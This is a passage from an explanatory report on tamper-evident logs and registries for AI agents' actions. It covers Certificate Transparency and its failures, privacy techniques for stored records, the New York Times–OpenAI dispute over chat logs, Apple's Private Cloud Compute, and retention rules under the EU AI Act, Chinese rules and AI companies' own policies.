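| Timestamping authority | The authority | Low | The timestamps, if others have copies |
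| Blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Medium | The hashes, but not the records |

A blockchain has the partial advantage that strangers can use it without first agreeing on whose log or timestamps to trust. The shop still has to rely on the software company to say which blockchain account is its own. The company could secretly anchor two histories from two accounts and later reveal whichever suited it. The shop could prevent this by writing the account into their contract, but they could just as easily name a witness in that contract.

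Somebody also has to watch the blockchain, because an operator can delay an anchor while it alters the records. *Agent Flight Recorder* itself suggests that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. Most companies that rent an agent would be in that position. Anchoring is more attractive when agents from unrelated organisations deal with each other without any prior arrangement.

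### Certificate Transparency and how it became compulsory

The largest test of these ideas has been in web security. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's public key to its domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. A browser trusts many such companies, and traditionally any of them could issue a certificate for any site, so the bank's security depended on the most careless one.

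In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how this break-in led to Certificate Transparency, which aimed to put every certificate in public Merkle-tree logs. The logs give a domain's owner a chance to find certificates wrongly issued in its name, but they do not prevent anyone from issuing them.

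Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their own mistakes, so browser makers began requiring them to log certificates publicly. Chrome started in January 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and applied the rule to all new certificates in April 2018. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. Until recently, a certificate authority could still issue an unlogged certificate to a customer who didn't need browsers to accept it. Chrome ended this exception in its rules for certificate authorities on 15 June 2026, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had stopped letting customers opt out of logging two weeks earlier.

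Adding an entry to a huge tree takes time, and a website owner wants a certificate now. The logs handle this with a signed promise:

1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate, a near copy of the certificate with a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. In the older log design this is 24 hours.
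3. The certificate authority puts the promises into the final certificate.
4. The browser checks the signatures on the promises, and rejects a certificate that has too few.
5. Auditors later ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one after the deadline, the signed promise is evidence against it.

An attacker can therefore use a bad certificate for up to a day before its victim can see it in the log. Laurie and colleagues accepted this delay so that a slow log would not hold up anyone's website. Designers of a log of agent receipts would face the same choice, and a day is a long delay if the agent is moving money.

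*Static Certificate Transparency*, from the monitoring company MerkleMap, reports a database of more than 18 billion certificates logged since 2013. If they were all in one tree, an inclusion proof would need 35 hashes. In practice, operators split their logs by the year their certificates expire, so that they can eventually close old logs.

A newer log design is easier to run. It publishes the tree as fixed files, called tiles, which any web cache can store, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Older logs compute an answer to each request. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* argues that cheaper logs make the whole system stronger. Tile-based logs can also be much faster. Google Chrome's *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs* proposed to consider only those with a merge delay of 10 seconds or less.

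Chrome now accepts the new logs, though DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome wanted the older kind to continue while the new ones were still being proven. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, announced in *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt CT Log Changes* that it would close its last older-style logs at the end of February 2026, leaving two of the new type.

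MerkleMap objects that a tiled log can't be searched by hash. For certificates this is a modest loss, because the new logs include the entry's position in the signed promise, which is enough to find the right tiles. It would matter more to the shop, because someone who suspects that a receipt exists but has never received a promise for it would have to search the entire log or rely on a separate index.

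### A certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it through the logs. The precertificate was valid for only one day and came from an internal test at Symantec. Symantec could not dismiss it as a draft, because the rules treat a wrongly issued precertificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate.

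After an investigation, Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. After a second audit, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Its first inquiry had missed all of these, even though Symantec kept its own audit logs.

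The public logs were only partly responsible for this. They provided the first evidence, but the rest came out because of Google's power over Symantec. It also helped that the victim was Google, which made Chrome, ran one of the logs and employed people to read them. Chrome required logging for only one type of certificate at the time, and Sleevi wrote that logging the others might have exposed the problem sooner.

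Google used that power again when it required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, and later planned to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificates in stages. eWEEK reported that Symantec called Google's claims irresponsible and exaggerated. Symantec also complained, according to eWEEK, that Google had singled it out when other certificate authorities had made similar mistakes, but the logs still made Symantec's own mistakes undeniable.

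### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina sent them to the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice for more than eighteen months, until people outside the company pointed them out in September 2025.

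Cloudflare was better placed than most organisations to notice unexpected certificates, because it operates certificate logs and offers its customers a monitor that alerts them to such certificates. By its own account, it failed in three ways. First, the monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Second, Cloudflare hadn't built good enough filters, and it has so many names and certificates that its staff couldn't review the alerts by hand. Third, it hadn't switched on alerts for all of its domains because there were too many irrelevant ones.

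Cloudflare almost missed even the warnings from outside. Someone posted about the certificates on Hacker News on 1 September. Two reports then reached Cloudflare through its programme for security researchers, and staff misjudged both. On 3 September, the team responded to a message on a public mailing list, and declared an incident 35 minutes later.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, which Fina said it had created by mistake during testing. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's systems did. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that uses its address service doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

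All the cryptography in this case worked, and the entries were genuine, permanent and public, but they protected nobody until a person read them. Anyone who sets up a registry for AI agents should therefore decide at the outset who will read it, how they will filter it, and who will respond to their reports. Otherwise the registry will still be useful for settling disputes afterwards, but not for discovering problems.

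### A log that one bit destroyed

In June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log, rebuilt the tree and got a different root from the one the log had signed. Its developer, Andrew Ayer, traced the fault to a single entry and flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until the result matched the tree (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). One bit was wrong, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

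The operator could not repair the log. It had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, so signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have contradicted the first. It also could not replace the entry with one that matched the wrong hash, because finding such an entry would mean breaking SHA-256. The log became read-only, and browser vendors prepared to stop relying on it.

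Yeti 2022's failure did not affect web users, because browsers require each certificate to carry promises from several logs and still count a failed log's promise if the log was in good standing when it made it. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, also without affecting users. More have failed since, including Yeti 2025, a log from the same family that Chrome retired after unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

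Checking a tamper-evident log doesn't show whether a fault was an accident or an attack, and even an honest operator can't correct an entry, because a dishonest one could use the same ability to rewrite entries. A payment service that sends its receipts to only one log could therefore lose the use of that log through no fault of its own. Certificate authorities learned to expect such losses, partly because browsers required them to use more than one log. A registry of agents' actions should have the same rule from the beginning, while it is still easy to introduce.

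### Where the comparison with AI fails

Certificate Transparency shows that public logs can grow to billions of entries and survive errors and the failure of whole logs. People who propose logs for AI agents often cite it as proof that the approach works, but several conditions that made it succeed are missing for agents.

Anyone can read certificate logs without harming a customer, because websites already show their certificates to every visitor. An agent's records may contain medical questions or company secrets, so a public log of them can hold only commitments or encrypted text, which look like random characters to a stranger. The outsiders who spotted the 1.1.1.1 certificates could not have spotted a bad refund in such a log. Only the shop, or someone it gives a key to, could read the records.

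Agents could also produce far more records than the 18 billion entries in Certificate Transparency. If a million agents each produced 10,000 records a day, the number Sharif assumed for one agent, they would pass that total in under two days. Proofs would still be short, since a year of such records would need about 42 hashes per proof instead of 35. Monitoring every record would be harder, because the hashes alone would come to 320 gigabytes a day.

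Certificate logs also keep out junk by accepting only certificates from recognised authorities. Ayer notes that without that rule, anyone could generate unlimited certificates and flood the logs. A log of agents' actions would need its own list of recognised signers, such as the payment services and websites that issue receipts, and someone would have to decide who belongs on it.

Agents also have no equivalent of the browser makers, a handful of companies that could make an unlogged certificate useless by refusing to accept it. An agent deals with thousands of separate services, and each would have to refuse unlogged requests on its own. Card networks and large banks could perhaps impose such a rule for payments, but it is hard to see who could do so for email.

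The most serious difference is that a domain's owner knows which certificates it requested. Google could tell without investigating that it had never asked Thawte for a certificate. An agent's owner has usually asked for a result and left the steps to the agent, so the owner has no list of expected actions to compare with the log. A receipt for an £84 refund looks to the shop like the receipt for any other refund.

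The shop can write rules to replace the missing list, such as one that flags every refund that exceeds the price of the item reported broken. That rule would have caught the £84 payment on the day it happened. But the receipt doesn't include the customer's complaint, so the monitor would also need the conversation from the software company's own log. Rules like this find only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, and they produce false alarms. If there are too many, the shop will have alerts that nobody has time to read, as Cloudflare did.

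## Protecting the people whose data is recorded

The shop's monitor would have to read what customers had written to catch an excessive refund. Most useful checks on agents have this privacy problem, because a thief or a nosy employee could also use the records that help an investigator.

### What a registry can expose

The full record of the £84 refund contains the customer's number and complaint. It also contains a note the agent saved from another customer's chat a month earlier, so it exposes somebody who had nothing to do with the refund. And it reveals a business secret useful to fraudsters: the agent can refund up to £100 without asking anyone.

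Prompts are often more revealing than actions. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists passwords, files, payment details and "sensitive conversations" among the things people entrust to ChatGPT. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because much of what they do passes through a few operators.

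Sello, Figuera's protocol, encrypts the contents of its receipts, but anyone can still see which service signed each one, which log holds it, when the log accepted it, and the hash of the access token. If an agent uses one token with several services, the receipts all carry the same hash, so a stranger can group them. If a group contains a receipt from a cancer clinic's booking service on Monday and one from a life insurer on Tuesday, the stranger might infer, without decrypting either, that the agent's user may have cancer and be seeking life insurance. A retailer that sold the same agent a shirt can link the group to a name, because it has the token and the delivery address.

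Figuera acknowledges this leak and requires each token to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data, so that outsiders can't guess it. This doesn't prevent the leak to services that received the token legitimately. Using a separate token for each service would break up the group, but the owner would then have to keep track of every token to find the receipts.

### Why hashing a phone number doesn't hide it

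A registry could store the hash of a customer's phone number instead of the number. This looks anonymous, but there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can manage, trying them all takes

$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{9}\ \text{per second}} = 10\ \text{seconds}$$

The attacker can save the results and look up every other number in the registry almost instantly.

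Agents' records are often just as easy to guess. If a refund request contains only a four-digit order number and an amount up to £100, there are about 100 million possibilities (10,000 order numbers × 10,000 amounts in pence), and hashing them all takes a tenth of a second. Replacing such requests with plain hashes in a log therefore hides very little.

A salted commitment prevents this if the salt is random, secret and different for each record. With a 128-bit salt, testing even one phone number against every possible salt would take about $10^{22}$ years at the same speed. But if the registry stores the salt next to the commitment, a thief who copies both again needs only ten seconds per record.

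The same phone number now looks different in every record, so an investigator cannot search for it, or count how many refunds one customer received, without asking whoever holds the salts to open the records. A keyed hash mixes one secret key into every number, so the same number produces the same hash in every record, but anyone who has the key can run the ten-second attack.

### What other protections cost an investigator

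Encrypting records to the owner stops thieves and the log's operator from reading them, but it also lets an owner under investigation withhold them by refusing to decrypt them or claiming to have lost the key. If the key really is lost, every past receipt becomes permanently unreadable, and Sello has no recovery method. Figuera's idea of also encrypting each receipt to a regulator, whose public key would come from an official list, would stop owners from withholding records. Nobody has built this yet, and the regulator's key could open the receipts of every owner in the country.

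Splitting that key among several organisations would reduce the danger. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret $s$ is hidden in a formula with a random number $a$ and a large prime $p$:

$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod p$$

The regulator gets $f(1)$, a court gets $f(2)$ and a privacy authority gets $f(3)$. A single share fits every possible secret equally well. Any two shares determine $s$. For example, the regulator and the court can compute $2f(1) - f(2)$. The scheme still works if one share is lost, but two organisations must agree before anyone can read anything, which is slow if an agent is still moving money. If the secret is a master key, reassembling it once opens every record. Giving each record its own key and splitting each of those keys would be safer, because one approval would then open only one record.

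Searches need protection too. If a regulator asks a log for every receipt under one token, the log's operator learns who is under investigation and could warn them. Private information retrieval prevents this. In its simplest form, two servers hold identical copies of the log, and the regulator wants entry $i$:

1. The regulator picks a random set of entries and asks the first server to combine them with XOR, an operation in which anything combined with itself cancels out.
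2. It asks the second server to do the same with that set, but with entry $i$ added if it was absent or removed if it was present.
3. It combines the two answers. Everything cancels except entry $i$.

Each server receives only a random set, but has to process about half the log for every search, or roughly 230 gigabytes for a billion Sello receipts. More advanced schemes reduce the traffic, but a server generally still has to process every entry, because skipping one would reveal that it wasn't the one sought. The two-server version also fails if the servers compare requests. Figuera expects significant overhead and would reserve private lookup for users with a strong need for privacy. Downloading the whole log hides the search just as well, if the regulator can handle that much data.

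Redaction means removing names and other identifying details before handing over records. It needs no new cryptography, but it lets the holder of the records, who may be the party under investigation, decide what the investigator sees. This went badly in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

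According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people using the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who used the models through its programming interface. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored. OpenAI argued that the order broke its privacy promises to users on mere speculation that the data might contain something useful. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it was still storing some data from April to September.

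The parties then fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI complained in its November post that the *Times* had originally demanded 1.4 billion. In their joint motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say they requested 120 million and reluctantly agreed to start with 20 million, the number OpenAI had proposed. The 20 million were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

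OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample and offered to search it and hand over only the conversations that might contain *Times* text. The publishers had pointed out that Anthropic agreed to produce five million prompts and answers in another copyright case. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had volunteered them, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether wholesale production was appropriate.

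A *Times* spokesperson said in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* points out that nobody had asked or even notified the users, and doubts that anonymisation would protect them. That doubt seems reasonable, since a long conversation about someone's job, town and illness can identify them without containing a name.

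Judge Wang sided with the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that district judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

OpenAI had by then delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, or almost a thousand per conversation. Wang called the sample "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. According to the News Plaintiffs, the redactions still covered some of the publishers' own names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

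In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, bringing the total across the two orders to about 108 million. The new batch dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The lawyers still had to agree on privacy safeguards for these conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

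The News Plaintiffs filed the sanctions motion in July. They accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and of losing more than a million of those chosen for the sample while the preservation order was in force. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it would need a new system to search its logs, although it had already built search tools and had a set of 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. The public version of the motion omits much of the testimony behind these accusations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). It called its conduct routine for a large case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

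No court appears to have ruled on sanctions yet. The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was also undecided on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

If the sample did lose a million conversations, the publishers can't tell whether the missing ones were typical. OpenAI's offer to search the sample would have protected more users, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. An external registry could have helped with both problems by holding the sample independently and running a search both sides had agreed on, but it would also have been one more organisation holding 20 million private chats.

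### The case against recording everything

Opponents of broad recording can point to this lawsuit as an example of mission creep. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a divorce in 2023 had no reason to expect that the conversation might become evidence in a case about newspaper articles. Nobody had to act in bad faith for this to happen. A registry of agents' actions would also be useful to tax inspectors, immigration officers and divorce lawyers, and many of their requests would be lawful.

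People may also censor themselves if they expect to be recorded. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Asking a chatbot about a symptom or an abusive partner is more personal than reading an encyclopedia, so the effect on chatbot use could well be larger, though that is a guess. The harm is hard to measure because there is no direct record of the questions people decide not to ask.

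Records can also be stolen. In 2020, a blackmailer who had stolen therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo demanded money from individual patients. Chat logs can be just as intimate as therapy notes. Hash chains and witnesses don't protect against theft, because they detect changes to records, and a thief can copy a record without changing it.

Whoever holds the records also gains power. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could use the records for unjustified surveillance. This concern is especially strong for an external registry that collects full records from many operators. Each operator can already see its own customers, but the registry holder could see which companies were buying from each other and who had begun consulting lawyers. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts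 Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data at all.

European judges accepted much of this reasoning in a case about telephone and internet records. The EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive made communications companies store data about everyone's calls and messages so that the police could use it later. *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, explains that the data showed whom people had contacted and how, when, where and how often, but not what they had said.

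The Court of Justice of the European Union struck the directive down on 8 April 2014. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found "a wide-ranging and particularly serious interference" with private life that went beyond what was strictly necessary (*The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014). The directive covered the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. 5RB's *Court rules Directive to be a serious and disproportionate interference* lists other missing limits, including firm criteria for how long to keep the data, sufficient safeguards against abuse, and a guarantee that the data would be irreversibly destroyed afterwards. In *The CJEU rules that Data Retention Directive is invalid* (2014), the EU's data protection supervisor welcomed the judgment as a limit on blanket surveillance.

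The judgment concerned a legal duty to store data, so it doesn't prevent a bank from voluntarily signing receipts. A law that required a registry entry for every agent's action would face the same objections. Such a law could be struck down even if the entries left out content, because the directive had left it out too.

### Recording less and restricting access

Supporters of registries can answer many of these objections by recording less. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher. American regulators already do something similar with derivatives traders, collecting their identifying details once they pass a certain trading volume. The European court moved in this direction in a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net. It allowed targeted retention, and general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to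 its national security.

Assigning the risk levels in advance is difficult. An assistant that summarises email would probably be rated low-risk, yet the EchoLeak attack began with an email. Levels based on what an agent can access, such as private files or a bank account, would probably work better than levels based on its operator's description.

Access can be restricted even when the records are detailed. Under the scheme Chan and colleagues outline, most users of a registry would see only summary statistics, perhaps with random noise added to protect individuals. Others would see records without names. An investigator who needed to identify someone would have to show a compelling reason and might need approval from an independent adjudicator, much as the police need a warrant.

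A warrant requirement is valuable but limited. In the OpenAI case, judges reviewed the publishers' requests and still ordered OpenAI to hand over about 108 million conversations. To protect people who have nothing to do with a case, the rules should also require each request to name a particular task, account or period. Access rules don't stop a thief, so they work best together with split keys.

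Recording actions but not conversations keeps the most sensitive material out of the registry. The registry would show that an agent paid a clinic, but not what its owner had told it about the illness. However, it would also have no record of false promises or misread instructions.

The operator can recover some of that by entering a commitment to the conversation in the registry and leaving the text and the salt with the customer, who can reveal them in a dispute. This seems the best default for ordinary consumer agents, although it relies on customers to keep their copies and on operators to commit to the real conversation.

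### Recording the software instead of the user

Apple chose a quite different design for Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process on its own. Apple keeps a public record of the software its servers run and no record of what users ask. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone obtains attestations from a group of servers, showing which software each one is running.
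2. It rejects any server whose software doesn't appear in a public, append-only log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it, and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the request, answers it, and deletes both the request and the answer.

The servers have no remote login that would let Apple's staff look at a request in progress, and they can send out only the kinds of technical data that Apple has specified in advance. Apple also promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, so that outside researchers can check these claims. The researchers still have to trust the hardware, which Apple also designs.

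| Question | Could an investigator answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was the server running software that Apple had logged? | Yes, from the attestation and the public log |
| Could that software save or leak requests? | Largely, by examining the published version, though this would not reveal tampering with the chips |
| Did Apple quietly give one user different software? | Yes, because the phone would reject software that wasn't in the log |
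| What did the model tell a particular user? | Only if the user or the phone kept a copy |
| Did the model mislead thousands of people last March? | No, unless enough of them came forward |
| Who used the service to plan a fraud? | No, not from Apple's records |

A court can't order Apple to hand over conversations it never kept. The same protection applied to OpenAI's customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading ChatGPT messages.

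The design suits a personal assistant, because the user usually has the most to lose from a leak. It is much less suitable for the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues imagine. If that agent ran on servers that kept nothing, the employer's privacy would be well protected, but a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have no record to request.

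## Setting retention periods and deleting entries

Apple's servers keep a request only until they have answered it. Most registries need to keep records much longer, because harm can surface long after the action that caused it. A rejected job applicant may not suspect discrimination until months later, when they learn who got interviews. But each extra month adds to storage costs and to what a thief could steal or a court could demand. If agents generate records at a constant rate, keeping them for two years means holding about 24 times as many as keeping them for 30 days.

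The date a retention period starts can matter as much as its length. In the refund example, the agent overpaid on 3 November because of a note it had saved from another customer's chat on 9 October. Suppose the shop deletes every record after 30 days and notices the overpayment on 30 November. It still has the refund's record, which it keeps until 3 December, but it deleted the October chat on 8 November, so nobody can find out how the note arose. A registry can avoid this by restarting an old record's retention period whenever a later action relies on that record. The total retention time would need an upper limit, or a frequently used note would preserve a customer's chat forever.

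### How long harm goes unnoticed

There are no good public figures on how long it takes people to discover harm done by agents, so the following example rests on an assumption. Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 120 days. This means that an undiscovered harm is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. If the operator keeps logs for $r$ days, the share of cases in which the log still exists at discovery is

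$$P(T \le r) = 1 - e^{-r/120}$$

where $T$ is the delay in days.

| Logs kept for | Cases with the evidence preserved |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% |
| 183 days | 78% |
| One year | 95% |
| Two years | 99.8% |

In more than half of all cases, the entries needed would be deleted under a one-month retention period but kept under a six-month one. Extending the period from one year to two doubles the stored data but saves the needed entries from deletion in fewer than one case in twenty.

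The choice of retention period also depends on how discovery times vary around the mean. Suppose instead that people discover 80% of harms after 15 days on average and the other 20% after 540 days on average. The overall mean is still 120 days, but 30 days of logs would now preserve the evidence in 70% of cases, and two years of logs in only 95%. Almost all the cases lost after two years would be slow ones, such as the planted memories that Pustozerova and colleagues fear could outlast a six-month log.

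An operator also can't safely use its own past incidents to estimate how long harms take to discover. If it deletes logs after 30 days, it can rarely confirm harms discovered later than that, so its confirmed cases will make discovery look faster than it is.

### Cockpit recordings lost to overwriting

Aviation has already debated how long to keep recordings. A cockpit voice recorder stores sound in a loop, which has been two hours long on most American airliners. After an incident, someone has to cut the recorder's power before it records over the evidence.

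In January 2023, an American Airlines jet crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport without clearance while another airliner was taking off. The American Airlines jet then flew on to London, and its recorder overwrote the crew's conversation on the way. A year later, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The crew landed safely soon afterwards, but nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker in time to save the recording. By then, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had counted ten investigations since 2018 in which a recording was overwritten.

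The board had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. Europe already requires them on new large airliners, and a US law from May 2024 requires them on new aircraft and gives airlines until 2030 to install them on existing aircraft.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, objected that longer recordings would intrude on crews' privacy and make misuse or leaks more likely. A 25-hour recording can capture everything the crew said to each other over several flights, most of them uneventful. American law partly addresses this by forbidding the safety board to publish the audio, although the board may publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

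Flight data recorders, which store readings such as speed and altitude, had long kept 25 hours of data without comparable opposition. A registry could likewise keep records of an agent's actions for longer than records of its conversations. Aviation has an easier task in one respect, because a crew usually knows at once that something has gone wrong, while an agent's owner may not know for months.

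### The EU AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's refunds agent is probably not high-risk, so the minimum wouldn't apply.

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. When an employer rents a hiring agent, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

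| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Giving a competent authority access to logs under its control, after a reasoned request |

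The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events "throughout its lifetime", but this phrase does not set how long anyone must keep the records. The events are those that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The Act lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

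Logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, which could well be longer for a hiring agent. Other laws, "in particular" data protection law, can change the minimum, according to both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

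*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the authority to keep confidential what it receives under the access rule. None of these four articles requires an outside party to hold the logs or a hash chain to protect them, so a provider could meet the six-month rule with an ordinary private file.

None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 EU regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption doesn't cover those meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private employer could buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and never come under the log rules, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. The exemption will cover fewer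 systems if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including the duty to report serious incidents, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that people have had a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions since 2 August 2026, but the logging that could support an explanation won't be compulsory for another year. If an applicant asked why a company's agent had rejected them, the company could reply that it had kept no log, and it would not have broken the logging rules.

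### Periods in China and in finance

Since September 2025, China has had a narrower rule, which covers AI-generated content supplied without a visible label. Providers must normally put such a label on content that could mislead people, but they may omit it at a user's request if their contract makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. They must then keep "the relevant logs" for at least six months, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

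The rules require logs in the cases where tracing is hardest. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number, but many apps strip metadata. A newspaper with a photograph stripped in this way would depend on the log, which the provider may delete after six months. The rules don't specify what the log must contain.

Financial rules require much longer periods. Under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027 (an existing directive applies until then), banks and other covered businesses must keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends. Because the period starts when the relationship ends, a bank could hold the record of a payment made at the start of a ten-year relationship for 15 years. If an agent made that payment, the bank could still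 have the amount and recipient more than 14 years after the instruction behind it was deleted.

### What AI companies keep

The companies that run the most widely used models have generally kept business customers' data for less than six months. The table gives the periods in their published policies in the second half of 2025. The companies change these policies fairly often, so a contract should state the period instead of referring to a web page.

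| Company | Consumer chats | Business use through its programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training on them | Up to 30 days |
| Google | 18 months by default, which users can change; up to three years for chats seen by human reviewers | 55 days for the Gemini interface |

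Agent records can have their own retention periods. When OpenAI launched its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it kept deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days, three times as long as it kept deleted ChatGPT conversations, to help it investigate abuse.

Suspected usage policy violations can also extend the retention period. Anthropic kept flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. Keeping these records longer is sensible for investigating deliberate misuse, but it depends on the software flagging the right conversations. The £84 refund broke no usage policy, so its record would have expired after the usual period.

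Even zero-retention contracts have exceptions. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI still kept images that its software flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

These periods cover only the model company's copy. The software company that built the refunds agent can log the same conversation and keep it as long as its contracts and the law allow. Under a zero-retention contract, that log may be the only one, and if the software company deletes or alters it, the model company cannot contradict the software company's account. A commitment in an external registry is most valuable in this situation.

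### Deleting from a log that doesn't allow it

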